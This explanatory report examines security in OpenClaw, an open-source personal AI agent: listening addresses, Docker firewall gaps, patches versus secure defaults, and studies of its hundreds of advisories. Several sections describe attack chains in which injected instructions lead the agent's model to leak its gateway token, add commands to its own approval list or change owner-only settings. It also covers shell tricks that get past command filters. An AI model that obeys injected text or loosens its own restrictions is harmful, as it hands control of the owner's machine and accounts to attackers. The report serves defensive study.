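# Secure Defaults and Patching in Open-Source AI Agent Software

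## What agent software exposes, and the two ways of protecting it

Agent software connects a language model to tools, files, accounts or a command line so that it can act for a user. The software turns some of the model's output into commands and runs them, so an agent can search a mailbox, edit a spreadsheet or install a program, while a chatbot on a website only returns text. Much of this software is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change its code, and many people host it themselves on a laptop, an office server or a rented machine in a data centre. No company looks after the service for them. The owner decides who can connect to it, whether a caller needs a password and what the agent may do without approval, or accepts the default settings.

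### One request, step by step

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people can reach through chat apps such as Telegram, Slack and Discord. An owner who is away from home might ask it over Telegram to find last month's electricity bill in their email and save it in the tax folder. The message goes to the gateway, the server process on the owner's machine through which users, apps and models reach the agent. To collect the message, the gateway presents a bot token, a secret string that Telegram issued when the owner set up the connection.

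The gateway adds the message to the conversation so far, attaches descriptions of the agent's tools, and sends all of it to a language model. If a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs the model, the gateway must also send an API key, which identifies the account that pays. The model returns text, which can include a structured request to run a certain command with certain arguments. The agent software, not the model, executes the command on the owner's machine, normally with the rights of the user account that started the gateway. To search the mail, the software also needs a credential for the mail account. It sends the output back to the model, which may return further command requests before it writes a reply, and the gateway posts the reply in Telegram.

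That one errand used a chat token, a model key and a mail credential. The commands could also have read anything else the same user account could access, such as login keys for other servers or a web browser's cookies. The gateway also has its own credential, a token or password, because the owner may connect to it directly from a browser or phone. Anyone who has that credential can make the gateway use all the other credentials.

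An attacker therefore has two main ways in. One is to connect to the gateway as if they were the owner, which network settings and passwords help prevent. The other is to place instructions where the agent will read them, such as in an email, and hope that the model follows them. Protection against this depends on how much the agent may do without asking.

### Loopback and wildcard addresses

A program that accepts connections listens on an address and a port. The port is a number that identifies the program on the machine; OpenClaw's gateway uses 18789 by default. The address determines which networks the connections can come from, and most machines have several addresses. Every computer has the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach. A laptop on Wi-Fi also has an address on that network, and a rented server usually has one on the public internet.

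A program that listens on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from its own machine, while one that listens on 0.0.0.0, the wildcard address, accepts them on every network the machine is connected to. On a home network, the wildcard address mostly exposes the program to other devices in the house, because the router drops unsolicited incoming connections. On a rented server without a firewall, it exposes the program to the whole internet, which is easy to miss when writing a setup guide on a laptop.

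Loopback protects less when a program sits behind a reverse proxy, a second web server that owners often add for encryption. If the proxy runs on the same machine, every request it passes on comes from 127.0.0.1, including a stranger's, so a gateway that trusts local callers will trust the stranger too. *Network exposure*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, describes how the gateway checks requests for the headers that proxies add and stops treating requests that carry them as local.

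### Containers and the host firewall

Many owners run server software in a container, a packaged environment with its own files, private network address and loopback. Docker is the best-known tool for this. A program listening on 127.0.0.1 inside a container can receive connections only from inside that container. Docker forwards traffic from the host machine to the container's private network address, so the program doesn't receive it. Software in containers therefore usually listens on the wildcard address, 0.0.0.0. OpenClaw's gateway listens on loopback by default on an ordinary machine, but it uses 0.0.0.0 if it detects that it is in a container and the owner has not chosen an address.

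Docker blocks outside connections to a container's ports until the owner publishes them, although other containers on the same network can still connect. Publishing a port maps a port on the host to one in the container. The usual short form of the command, `-p 8080:80`, opens port 8080 on every address the host has, which Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* calls "insecure by default". To limit access to programs on the host, the owner has to write `-p 127.0.0.1:8080:80`, but in Docker versions before 28.0.0, other machines on the same local network segment could still connect.

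A host firewall often does not catch such a slip. On Ubuntu and similar systems, many owners use UFW, a simple front end to the Linux kernel's packet filter. UFW's rules for incoming connections apply to packets addressed to the host itself. When a packet arrives for a published port, Docker's translation rule first changes its destination to the container's address. The kernel then treats it as traffic passing through the host and checks it against a separate chain of rules, which includes Docker's own. Docker warns that if its rules accept the packet, the kernel never checks it against rules the owner appended after them.

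*The dangers of UFW Docker* (2014) gives a first-hand example. The writer ran MongoDB in a container on a server where UFW was active and listed only port 22, for remote login, as open. The writer could still connect to the database from a laptop, using the server's public address and port 27017, and got a working prompt.

Docker reserves a firewall chain called DOCKER-USER for the owner's own rules, which take effect before Docker's. OpenClaw supplies a set of rules to paste in that allows private address ranges and ports 80 and 443, and drops other new connections. IPv6 needs a second set, and an owner who adds the wrong network interface name can disable the blocking rule without any warning. The exemption for ports 80 and 443 applies to port numbers inside the container, because Docker rewrites a packet's destination before the packet reaches this chain. A web server published as `8080:80`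 therefore stays open to everyone, since it uses port 80 inside the container.

### Counting exposed instances

An exposed instance is an installation that answers connections from the public internet, whether or not it asks for a credential. Most counts of exposed instances come from Shodan and Censys, which are search engines for internet-connected machines. Their scanners try internet addresses on a long list of ports and store the responses, such as greetings, page titles and encryption certificates. A researcher then searches the stored responses for some trait of the product and reports the number of matching records as the count.

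The number of records in a search engine can be higher or lower than the number of exposed machines. A home connection may get a new address every few days, and if the search engine keeps old records, one computer appears several times. A server with two addresses, or with the same program on two ports, also counts twice. Some records are honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to imitate vulnerable software and log attacks. These can multiply after a product has been in the news, inflating counts made at that time. Other errors lower the count. Scanners cannot try every IPv6 address because there are too many, and they can miss a program that its owner moved to an unusual port.

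The scanning error that matters most for judging defaults is counting password-protected servers along with open ones. A server that requires a password still responds to a scan, if only with a login page. OpenClaw's gateway, for example, answers basic health checks without a credential but refuses connections that would control the agent. To tell whether a server is open, a researcher has to send a further request and see whether it succeeds, and many don't because this may amount to unauthorised access. A count of exposed instances is therefore at best a rough count of machines an attacker could try to attack. Fewer would let an attacker in, and finding out how many run a version with a particular flaw requires a separate test.

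### What a patch does and what a default does

A patch is a code change that removes a known flaw, and it protects only the installations that apply it. Someone first has to discover and report the flaw. The maintainers then write a fix and release a new version, usually with a security advisory that names the affected versions. Each owner then has to install the new version. Until they do, their installation is as weak as before, and attackers can find the flaw more easily because the advisory and the changed code show them where to look.

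A default is the value a setting has when the person installing the software does not choose one. Software is secure by default if it is protected without any configuration and removing the protection takes a deliberate act. Maintainers choose the defaults before they know which flaws the code contains. If a gateway has a flaw that lets any caller run commands without logging in, but listens only on loopback, the flaw remains but a stranger on the internet cannot reach the gateway to exploit it. The same default also protects against similar flaws that are found later or never reported.

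A patch removes one flaw completely, but only after someone has discovered the flaw, and every owner has to install it. A secure default is in place before discovery and limits all the flaws that attackers can reach only by getting past it, though it removes none of them. Listening only on loopback therefore doesn't protect against a malicious email that the agent reads, and a compulsory password doesn't help when the flaw is in the code that checks passwords.

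A new default also mainly affects new installations. An older installation may have the previous value written into its configuration file, and maintainers are reluctant to override it because an update that closes a port breaks systems people rely on. Owners also undo defaults for sensible reasons. For example, anyone who wants to use the agent's control page on a phone has to make the gateway reachable from outside its own machine.

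Secure defaults and patching overlap when a new version refuses to start without protection, which engineers call failing closed. This reaches every owner who updates, even those who keep an old configuration. OpenClaw's gateway refuses to start if it is set to listen beyond loopback with no authentication configured, and it also rejects the example passwords printed in setup guides.

### Official definitions

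Governments have taken up the idea mostly by criticising manufacturers' reliance on patching. In April 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with the FBI, the National Security Agency and foreign partners, issued guidance that CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023) summarises as a roadmap for manufacturers. The agencies expanded the guidance that October, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview* contains the longer text. It argues that manufacturers have relied on fixing products after customers deployed them, and have left customers to apply the patches at their own expense. Manufacturers also tend to fix one instance of a flaw at a time, and researchers or attackers then find the same weakness elsewhere in the code.

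The guidance defines products as secure by default when they are "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques out of the box without added charge". Users should not have to take extra steps to be secure, and a product should make them acutely aware of the risk when they depart from a safe setting. Products should not have default passwords. The agencies especially criticize the "hardening guide", a document telling customers which settings to change after installation, because such guides are often hard to find or follow, and the people who most need them have the least time. By that standard, the firewall rules for Docker are a short hardening guide. The guidance also applies to makers of AI software, but it is not binding, and it acknowledges that well-designed products will still have vulnerabilities.

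The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes secure defaults a legal duty. Prighter's *Annex I*, a copy of the Act's essential requirements, includes both kinds of protection. Subject to a risk assessment, a product must come to market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and "with a secure by default configuration", unless a business customer agrees otherwise for a tailor-made product. The Act's list of definitions, in *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), has no entry for a secure default, which leaves much to interpretation. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of the other obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

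Much open-source software falls outside these duties. The Act covers it only when someone supplies it commercially, and the European Commission does not count software as commercial if its maker earns nothing from it. Orrick reports that, under the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026, a donation link or separately sold support does not by itself make a free program commercial, but using the program to make money from other products can. An organisation that sustains an open-source project meant for commercial use, without selling it, may count as a "steward". Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and report exploited flaws, but they face no fines. A company that offers both a free and a paid edition has a steward's duties for the free one. The Act does not restrict the default settings of an agent that an individual gives away and makes no money from.

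## OpenClaw's security advisories: why similar flaws kept appearing after each fix

Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as an experiment on his own Mac in Vienna and released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on 29 January. By mid-February it had 200,000 stars on GitHub. Steinberger had just joined OpenAI, and the project was becoming a foundation with OpenAI's support. Fort wrote at the time, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, that millions of people were running OpenClaw and very few were checking it for security flaws.

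That changed within weeks. GitHub lets anyone report a flaw privately to a project's maintainers, who then publish it as an advisory or close it as invalid. Steinberger later wrote on OpenClaw's blog that maintainers used to stop everything else for an advisory. Five a year had been annoying, he wrote, but fifteen a day broke the process.

### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), from Texas A&M University, is the most detailed study of these advisories. It classifies 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 and divides the period into three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first batch, and 247 more came between March and mid-April.

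The researchers assigned each advisory to one of ten parts of the system, based on where the flawed operation took place, and mapped those parts to the stages of an attack. For some flaws, they also compared the code just before and after the fix, which often shows what the original developers had assumed. Most of their more detailed counts, such as how many channel flaws had the same cause, come from an earlier, smaller snapshot of 190 advisories taken in February.

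| Part of OpenClaw | February 2026 (190 advisories) | April 2026 (470 advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Message channels | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command policy | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Other tools, such as files and browser | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Container sandbox | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Everything else | 5 (2.6%) | 17 (3.6%) |

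The gateway had the most advisories and the most serious ones, with 7 rated Critical and 47 rated High. The command policy, which decides what the agent may run without asking, fell from first place to third, although its count grew by 31. In all three of the largest groups, the researchers found the same few mistakes repeated in different files.

### Names that a sender could change

OpenClaw connects to each chat platform through an adapter, a separate piece of code written for that platform. The owner can give the adapter an allowlist of people whose messages the agent should obey. Chat platforms usually identify an account by both a permanent ID that the platform assigns and a name that the account holder can change.

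Before the fix, the Telegram adapter compared a sender's permanent ID with the allowlist and, if that failed, accepted a matching username instead. If an owner had listed "alice", a stranger who acquired that username could instruct the agent. This could even happen by accident, because people can give up a Telegram username and someone else can then register it.

The maintainers fixed this in February by deleting the username comparison, so that only numeric IDs counted. They also had to reverse an automated test that had required listed usernames to be accepted. Owners with usernames in their configuration would have lost access, so the maintainers added a repair command that looks up the numeric ID for each name.

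The fix was complete for Telegram, but the maintainers had corrected a function that only the Telegram adapter used. Each of OpenClaw's fifteen adapters had its own code for identifying the sender. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 13 of the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot to changeable names, on platforms including Nextcloud Talk, Google Chat, Discord, Matrix and iMessage. Ten others had a similar history. In these, several adapters accepted webhooks, the requests a platform sends to the gateway when something happens, without checking the platform's cryptographic signature. The cause was often an exception for requests that arrived through loopback or a proxy. In the Twilio adapter, which handles phone calls and texts, this exception was a documented option.

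The name problem came back in the spring. VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* describes how a code-scanning tool called agentgg turned past OpenClaw advisories into search patterns. One pattern, based on the allowlist mistake, matched code in the Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams adapters. The flaw was mostly in the startup code. An adapter might check permanent IDs correctly on every message, but when it started, it looked up any names on the allowlist and converted them to IDs. Someone who had taken a listed name before a restart could get their own ID added to the list. Discord and Matrix had already been among the thirteen, so even within one channel, fixing one piece of code had left the same mistake in another.

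OpenClaw's maintainers fixed the mistake in Slack and Discord about three months after they had understood and fixed it in Telegram. The Slack fix arrived in version 2026.5.3, according to OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86*, a copy of the project's advisory. The Discord fix followed in 2026.5.7, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates that flaw High. OpenClaw's version numbers begin with the year and month, so both fixes date from May 2026.

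Suwansathit and colleagues argue that requiring every adapter to identify senders through one shared function would have prevented all thirteen of the earlier flaws. That seems right, but such a function might not have prevented a later WhatsApp flaw. According to a record in NixOS's security tracker, versions from 2026.3.22 until 2026.6.6 accepted the ID of a WhatsApp group where they should have required the ID of an approved sender. This flaw entered the code in March, after the Telegram fix. A rule of accepting only permanent IDs would not have prevented it, because a group's ID is no easier to change than a person's. The shared function would have to establish what kind of thing an ID refers to, and developers would still have to get that right for each platform.

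### Commands judged by their text

OpenClaw can let an agent run some commands without asking the owner each time. To decide whether a command qualifies, the software works out from the text which program the command would start and with which options, then compares the result with a list. If the command passes, OpenClaw hands the text to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands on most servers. Before starting anything, the shell may join broken lines, replace variables with their values, or run one command to produce part of another. A filter that reads the text by simpler rules can therefore approve one command while the shell runs a different one.

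Between 22 and 24 February, the maintainers fixed three flaws of this type in three separate changes. One flaw was that the filter treated a line break inside quotation marks as an ordinary character. The shell removes such a line break and joins the text on either side, which could form a command the filter had not checked. The filter now rejects any command that contains such a line break.

Another flaw concerned programs that bundle many small tools in one file. The first word after the file's name determines which tool runs, so an owner who approved the file for one purpose could end up approving far more. The maintainers had to write a new module to inspect such commands because the existing code could not represent them. The remaining fix was to a filter that blocked certain dangerous options by their full names but let through the shortened forms that many programs also accept. The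 filter now expands a shortened option first and refuses any that it does not recognise.

Each of the three fixes makes the filter account for one more way that shells or programs behave. The filter still has to predict what will run, and an unknown number of other behaviors remain unaccounted for. ClawSpiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) reports that the security company Cyera disclosed four more OpenClaw flaws in April, and that one of them, CVE-2026-44115, was again a gap between checking a command and running it. The vulnerability database of the company Snyk includes another April case, in which files in a project folder could override settings that control OpenClaw itself. That flaw is classified as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs.

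Longer lists don't solve this easily. As the security firm Trail of Bits explains in *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), developers would have to know every option of every approved program to block only the dangerous ones, and common utilities have hundreds. Blocking all options would make the approved commands useless.

Suwansathit and colleagues suggest starting approved programs directly, with a fixed set of arguments and no shell. This would have prevented the line-break flaw. It alone would not have prevented the other two February flaws, because in those the program itself chooses the bundled tool or expands the shortened option. By September 2026, OpenClaw's release notes also mentioned an automatic command review that uses a language model. A model may recognise a harmful command that a text filter misses, but an attacker who has already misled one model with a malicious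 document may be able to mislead the reviewing model too.

### Permission checked in many places

The gateway's advisories have a less visible cause. OpenClaw had separate logic for accepting requests at each call site, a place where one piece of code calls another. That logic was usually written as if an earlier part of the system had already checked the request. Suwansathit and colleagues show how flaws at several call sites could together allow full control of the owner's machine.

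1. A model could name, as part of a tool request, the address of the gateway that the software should contact. The code passed the address on unchecked. Because the software sends its access token while it connects, a model that had read malicious instructions could cause it to send the token to an attacker's server.
2. The gateway treated anyone with the token as an authorised operator. Operators could run commands, and through the same route they could also rewrite the list of commands that needed no approval.
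3. Once an attacker's program was on that list, the agent's next request to run it went ahead with the full rights of the user account.

Each advisory behind this sequence was rated Moderate or High. Each assumption was reasonable if the people and programs on the other side were cooperative. An attacker elsewhere would also have to reach the gateway to use the stolen token, which is much harder if the gateway listens only on loopback.

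The maintainers restricted the address to the owner's configured gateways. They had to make this change in two places because the message code and the agent's tools each had their own copy of the unchecked step. They also removed the functions for editing approvals from the route that the attack used. These fixes closed the path that the researchers traced, but they did not add a central check of who started a request and whether that person or program may make the change.

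Other ways to get a similar result therefore remained. Snyk describes a flaw in two of the gateway's configuration commands that let a model, misled by injected instructions, change settings reserved for the owner. The threat feed CraftedSignal lists a flaw in the same two commands, CVE-2026-45006, which the maintainers fixed in version 2026.4.23. The commands for editing settings in April, like the function for editing approvals in February, gave the model a way to loosen its own restrictions.

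Suwansathit and colleagues recommend one policy check between the parts of the system, with every request carrying a record of where it came from. OpenClaw already does part of this for messages that one agent session sends to another, which used to look exactly like instructions from the user. The software now stores a label for their origin and adds a short note that the model can see. To stop a model that ignored the note, the software would have to use the label in its own permission checks. A single policy check would also require a substantial redesign, and a mistake in it would affect every route through it at once.

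### Using old advisories to find new flaws

If the same mistakes keep recurring, patterns drawn from earlier advisories should also match later ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University at Buffalo ran something close to this test in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*. They collected all 602 advisories that OpenClaw had published by 15 May. They could not recover the fix for 130 of them, and another 26 had no code that their tools could scan. For the remaining 446, they had the vulnerable code as it stood just before the fix.

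The team divided the advisories by date. From the 229 published before 1 April, they wrote search rules for two widely used code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL. They then ran the rules once on the 217 later advisories, which they had not looked at while writing the rules. The table gives the share of these later flaws that each scanner detected.

| Scanner | Standard rules | With rules from earlier advisories |
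|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

With standard rules, the two scanners together found 31.3% of the flaws. OpenClaw's maintainers run both scanners on proposed changes, so many of these flaws would have passed that check unless the maintainers' own rules caught them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figures to the standard rules, which mostly cover mistakes in ordinary web applications. Those rules have no patterns for agent code that builds prompts, loads skills or opens addresses supplied by a model.

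The new rules did less than four percentage points worse on the later advisories than on those the team had written them from. This is good evidence that the later flaws resembled the earlier ones, but it is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the team counted a flaw as detected if a rule flagged anything in a file that the fix had changed, even an unrelated line. On the complete OpenClaw code in June, each scanner produced about 3,500 to 3,800 warnings. The team checked 25 from each, and only three in each sample (12%) matched the pattern that the rule was supposed to find, so some of the detections in the main test must have been luck.

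The results also differ by type of flaw. With the new rules, both scanners detected 13 of 15 flaws in which the software followed a file shortcut out of its permitted folder, while Semgrep's standard rules had detected none. For incomplete lists of forbidden inputs, the new rules detected only 37.5% of flaws with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL. These flaws are hard to detect because the code doesn't show which entries are missing. Several of OpenClaw's fixes, including the February fix for its container sandbox, consist partly of such lists, so they can leave gaps that scanners are worst at finding.

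### The Trail of Bits review

In September 2026 OpenClaw announced the results of an outside review by Trail of Bits. The review was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI-funded programme in which security engineers use AI models to look for flaws in open-source projects and help fix them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week. The reviewers confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of OpenClaw's recap. Two were High severity, 16 Medium and 6 Low, and none was Critical. Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 include the maintainers' fixes for everything that needed action.

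Seven months after the first wave, reviewers were still finding similar kinds of flaw. In some, a permission did not carry over correctly when a request passed through several steps. Others arose because OpenClaw had more than one internal name for the same thing, or because it checked one thing and then acted on something slightly different. The reviewers also found that a task already running could keep access after the owner had withdrawn it. ClawBeat's summary doesn't identify the files involved, so readers can't tell how many of the 24 flaws were left over from earlier fixes and how many were in new code.

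### Other agents with command filters

Other open-source agents, like OpenClaw, judge commands by their text. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, which Ben Simon published on 30 June 2026, examined eleven other popular open-source agents, mostly for programming. Its detailed findings are more mixed than news coverage suggested. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), for example, presented the result as one flaw in ten products.

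Three of the ten, Hermes, opencode and Goose, filtered commands by matching their text against patterns, and the testers got around this with long-known shell features. Two more first split the command into words as a shell would, which stopped some tricks but not all. The other five had no such filter and relied on the user to approve each command, or on a container that users can switch off. In all, six of the eleven agents had a filter, and the testers got past five of them.

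The sixth was Continue, a programming assistant. Its filter splits a command into parts as the shell would, checks any nested commands, and prompts the user when it can't determine what will run. None of 21 test commands got through without a prompt, though Ben Simon acknowledges that some ways around the filter remain. In automatic mode, Continue's command-line version skips the prompts its filter calls for, and 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run.

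To exploit any of these agents, an attacker has to get the model to issue the harmful command, usually by hiding instructions in a file it reads. The agent also has to be running without human approval or outside its container, as it often is in automated build systems. The survey did not cover OpenClaw, but it shows that separate teams made the same mistake with command filters. It provides no such evidence about sender names or scattered permission checks.

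Flaws also recur in ordinary software. *X.js* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in packages for Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript programs, found 94 advisories where the test attack still worked on the version listed as fixed. Some of these advisories probably listed the wrong version. But when the researchers tested the latest release of each package, the attack still worked on two, with more than 980,000 and 500,000 weekly downloads, so those fixes had failed. Most of OpenClaw's repeated flaws are different because the original fix worked, but the same mistake existed elsewhere.

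### What the number of advisories measures

One objection is that OpenClaw has so many advisories because so many people are looking for flaws, and there is a lot of evidence for this. In about two weeks, an autonomous AI system from one company, AISLE, found 15 of the 73 flaws published by the end of the first wave. Steinberger calls every CVE against OpenClaw "a career trophy". More searching also turns up more flaws in projects with fewer advisories. Trail of Bits quotes the maintainer of another project, which had undergone a security audit the year before and had since been checked with AI by countless people. Its code still yielded nine new vulnerabilities in four days.

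The number of advisories also varies by source. According to OpenClaw, GitHub received 1,309 reports about the software between 10 January and 30 April. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports that claimed a Critical flaw, they published 14. Other trackers had far lower totals. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying AI agents, cites public trackers that listed just over 100 advisories after five months.

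The number of advisories depends partly on what the maintainers count as a flaw. OpenClaw assumes one trusted person per agent, so if several people share an agent and one of them misuses its tools, the maintainers consider that intended behavior. Many of the reports they rejected had no merit, such as those that merely showed that an agent able to run commands could run them. But a project that promised to protect users of the same agent from each other would have had to publish more advisories for the same code. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that version 2.0, released at the end of August, introduced sessions that several people can share. This makes the one-person assumption harder to maintain.

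OpenClaw's advisory count therefore doesn't show that it is less secure than an agent with ten advisories. Scrutiny is a weaker objection to the finding that flaws recur. It can explain why people reported the same mistake thirteen times, but the mistakes had to be in the code for people to find them. Searching with old advisories as a guide does favour repeats over new kinds of flaw. In the agentgg search, though, only the allowlist pattern found anything. The tool's other patterns, also based on past advisories, found nothing, which suggests that some old mistakes had not been repeated, or at least not in a form the tool could recognise.

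Steinberger wrote at the end of April that incoming reports had dropped significantly. Publication also slowed, but mostly in early March, from about 12 advisories a day in late February to about 5 a day from March to mid-April. Over the following month the rate was still above 4 a day, based on the difference between the Texas and Buffalo totals. These rates are consistent with his account because publication lags behind reporting, but they don't show that flaws were running out by mid-May.

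Severity looks more encouraging. Of the 446 advisories in the Buffalo study, 12 were Critical and 134 were High, about a third in total. In the Trail of Bits review, only 2 of 24 were High and none were Critical. At the earlier rate, about eight of the 24 would have been High or Critical, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The absence of Critical flaws is much weaker evidence of improvement, because they made up under 3% of the earlier set, and at that rate a batch of 24 would contain none about half the time.

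The two sets also differ in ways that could affect the ratings. The Buffalo set combines work by many researchers over three and a half months, some of whom were looking for the most dramatic flaw they could find. A single team carried out the September review and may have rated severity differently. The result is consistent with the maintainers having removed the easiest ways to take over an agent. It does not show how far the remaining flaws can be combined, because each severity rating describes only one flaw. For example, the February route from a model's output to full control of the machine needed no flaw rated above High.

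## OpenClaw's default settings: network access, the shared token and commands run without approval

Attackers can use many of these flaws only if they can reach the gateway, which depends largely on its settings. OpenClaw's default listening address depends on whether the gateway runs in a container. News reports in early 2026 often gave the default as 0.0.0.0, while OpenClaw's documentation and advisories give it as loopback, and each is right for some installations.

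### Loopback on ordinary machines, 0.0.0.0 in containers

On ordinary machines, the project's code history shows that the gateway has used the loopback address by default since at least February 2026. That month the contributor gumadeiras edited the list of gateway settings in a code change titled *Security: default gateway auth bootstrap and explicit mode none*, but did not change the line that gave loopback as the default. Before that edit, the gateway already refused to listen more widely without authentication. An advisory in GitLab's database, covering versions up to 2026.2.9, also describes loopback as the default. The evidence for January is indirect. In the notes for the release after 2026.1.9, OpenClaw announced that setup would now protect loopback gateways with a token, which suggests that loopback was already the usual choice.

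The February list doesn't include an exception for containers, but one existed by May. According to the notes for a test version of 2026.5.12, OpenClaw extended the exception to machines rented from the hosting company Fly, so that gateways there would use the same default address as in other containers. OpenClaw's *Security*, an overview from October, describes the project's defaults as conservative and lists container images as a deliberate exception.

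Even before that exception, OpenClaw users running it in Docker normally needed the wildcard address, 0.0.0.0, because Docker cannot forward outside traffic to a container's loopback. A report could therefore be correct that the gateway in a Docker installation listened on 0.0.0.0, but wrong to present this as the default for every installation.

### How gateways ended up on the internet

Some gateways were exposed to the internet despite the loopback default, because owners had several reasons to make them reachable. By early January, OpenClaw's documentation included a guide to running it in Docker on a server rented from Hetzner. If an owner published the gateway's port on such a server in the usual short form, Docker opened it on the server's public address. Other owners may have set the gateway to listen beyond loopback so they could use the control page from a phone.

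In a third route, the gateway still listens only on loopback, but the owner adds a reverse proxy or tunnel that forwards outside requests to it. Until the January change, setup did not create a token for loopback gateways by default. An owner who installed OpenClaw before then and put a proxy on the same machine could have let strangers reach a gateway that required no credential. The check that refused to start an unprotected gateway would not have caught this, because it was based on the listening address, which was still loopback.

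When OpenClaw's current gateway uses a token or password, it rejects requests passed on by a proxy on the same machine until the owner lists that proxy as trusted. It also rejects these connections when authentication is switched off.

A gateway on 0.0.0.0 and one behind a proxy give much the same response to an outside scan, so the scan cannot show how an instance became exposed. The number of exposed instances is therefore weak evidence about what the default was.

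### What the exposure counts measured

Censys counted about 21,000 exposed instances on 31 January 2026, using its stored scan responses, which include responses from password-protected servers. The project had taken the name OpenClaw two days earlier, and many installations were still running versions called Clawdbot or Moltbot, so the result of any such search depended on how many of the three names it covered.

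Other figures from the year are much smaller or much larger. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin's study of user reports, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), quotes a Reddit post about more than 900 exposed Clawdbot gateways that were leaking keys and chats because of configuration mistakes. That is a narrower group than the one Censys counted. ClawSpiral's headline about the four flaws that Cyera disclosed in the spring gave 245,000 servers, more than eleven times the Censys figure, but it does not separate servers that answered a scan from servers that ran a vulnerable version.

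OpenClaw was spreading quickly in those months, so the true number probably rose, but we can't tell by how much from these three figures. To measure growth, one organisation would have to repeat the same search on different dates and remove duplicates and decoys in the same way each time. The gateway had refused to listen beyond loopback without authentication since February at the latest, so many of the instances in the later count probably required a credential.

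### How the rules for connecting changed

OpenClaw's release notes record a series of changes to its access defaults during 2026.

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January | 2026.1.8 | Direct messages from strangers no longer reach the agent |
| January | the release after 2026.1.9 | Setup creates a token even for a loopback gateway |
| February | before 2026.2.24 | If no authentication setting exists, the gateway generates a token when it starts |
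| February | 2026.2.26 | The gateway checks which website a connection comes from for more kinds of browser client |
| March | 2026.3.31 (test version) | In one proxy setup, callers on the same machine now need the token |
| May | 2026.5.12 (test version) | Machines at Fly count as containers and listen on 0.0.0.0 |
| August | 2.0 | Setup stops network installations that would lack authentication |

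The first change, in version 2026.1.8, restricted who could give an agent instructions through chat apps. Before then, an agent whose owner had not set up an allowlist could obey anyone who found it, and strangers can find some Telegram bots by searching. OpenClaw marked the change as urgent in its release notes. An unknown sender now gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves that person. To restore the old behaviour, the owner has to set the message policy to open and add an asterisk to the allowlist.

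Before the February change by gumadeiras, OpenClaw's FAQ told owners who wanted a loopback gateway without authentication to delete the authentication settings from the configuration file. An owner could also leave those settings out by accident, for example by copying an incomplete file. After the change, the gateway generated and saved a random token if the setting was missing. An owner who wants no authentication now has to write `none`, and the gateway still refuses that setting on any address wider than loopback.

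The March change applied to gateways that rely on a proxy to identify users. These gateways had treated direct connections from the same machine as authenticated without a credential, and OpenClaw began to require the configured token for those connections. Of the changes in the table, only the one for Fly made a gateway listen more widely.

The gateway also rejects blank tokens, the example values in published guides, and the words "undefined" and "null", which a faulty setup script can write in place of a missing password. Rejecting example values guards against the kind of mistake that later exposed users of LiteLLM, another gateway. A separate audit command warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters, but the gateway still accepts them.

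According to *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026), setup in version 2.0 stops an installation that would be open to the network without authentication, before changing anything on the machine. In earlier versions, the gateway made this check when it started.

### Why the shared token gives full rights

OpenClaw's gateway divides an operator's powers into six groups: administration, approving commands, pairing devices, reading, writing, and reading the voice feature's secrets. In principle, an owner could let a dashboard read the agent's status but not change anything.

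The shared token does not allow this division. Every person and program that connects with it sends the same string, so the gateway cannot distinguish the dashboard from the owner and gives each of them all six groups of rights. A caller can include a header requesting fewer rights, but OpenClaw ignores that header when the caller uses the shared token or password. Obeying the header would add little protection, because a thief would leave it out.

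An owner who wants to grant narrower rights has to use an authentication method that identifies the caller. OpenClaw supports this through a proxy that logs each person in and passes their identity to the gateway. An owner who keeps the shared token can divide access only by running several gateways, each with its own token. The maintainers recommend separate gateways for people who do not trust one another.

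Device pairing limits what a thief can do with the token, but only for some kinds of connection. When a browser or phone connects to the gateway from another machine, it creates its own cryptographic key, and the owner has to approve the device. The gateway automatically approves direct connections from its own machine, and its HTTP interface for programs requires only the token. In January, OpenClaw reduced that risk by turning off one of the main HTTP routes, a copy of OpenAI's chat interface, by default.

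### A web page that reached a loopback gateway

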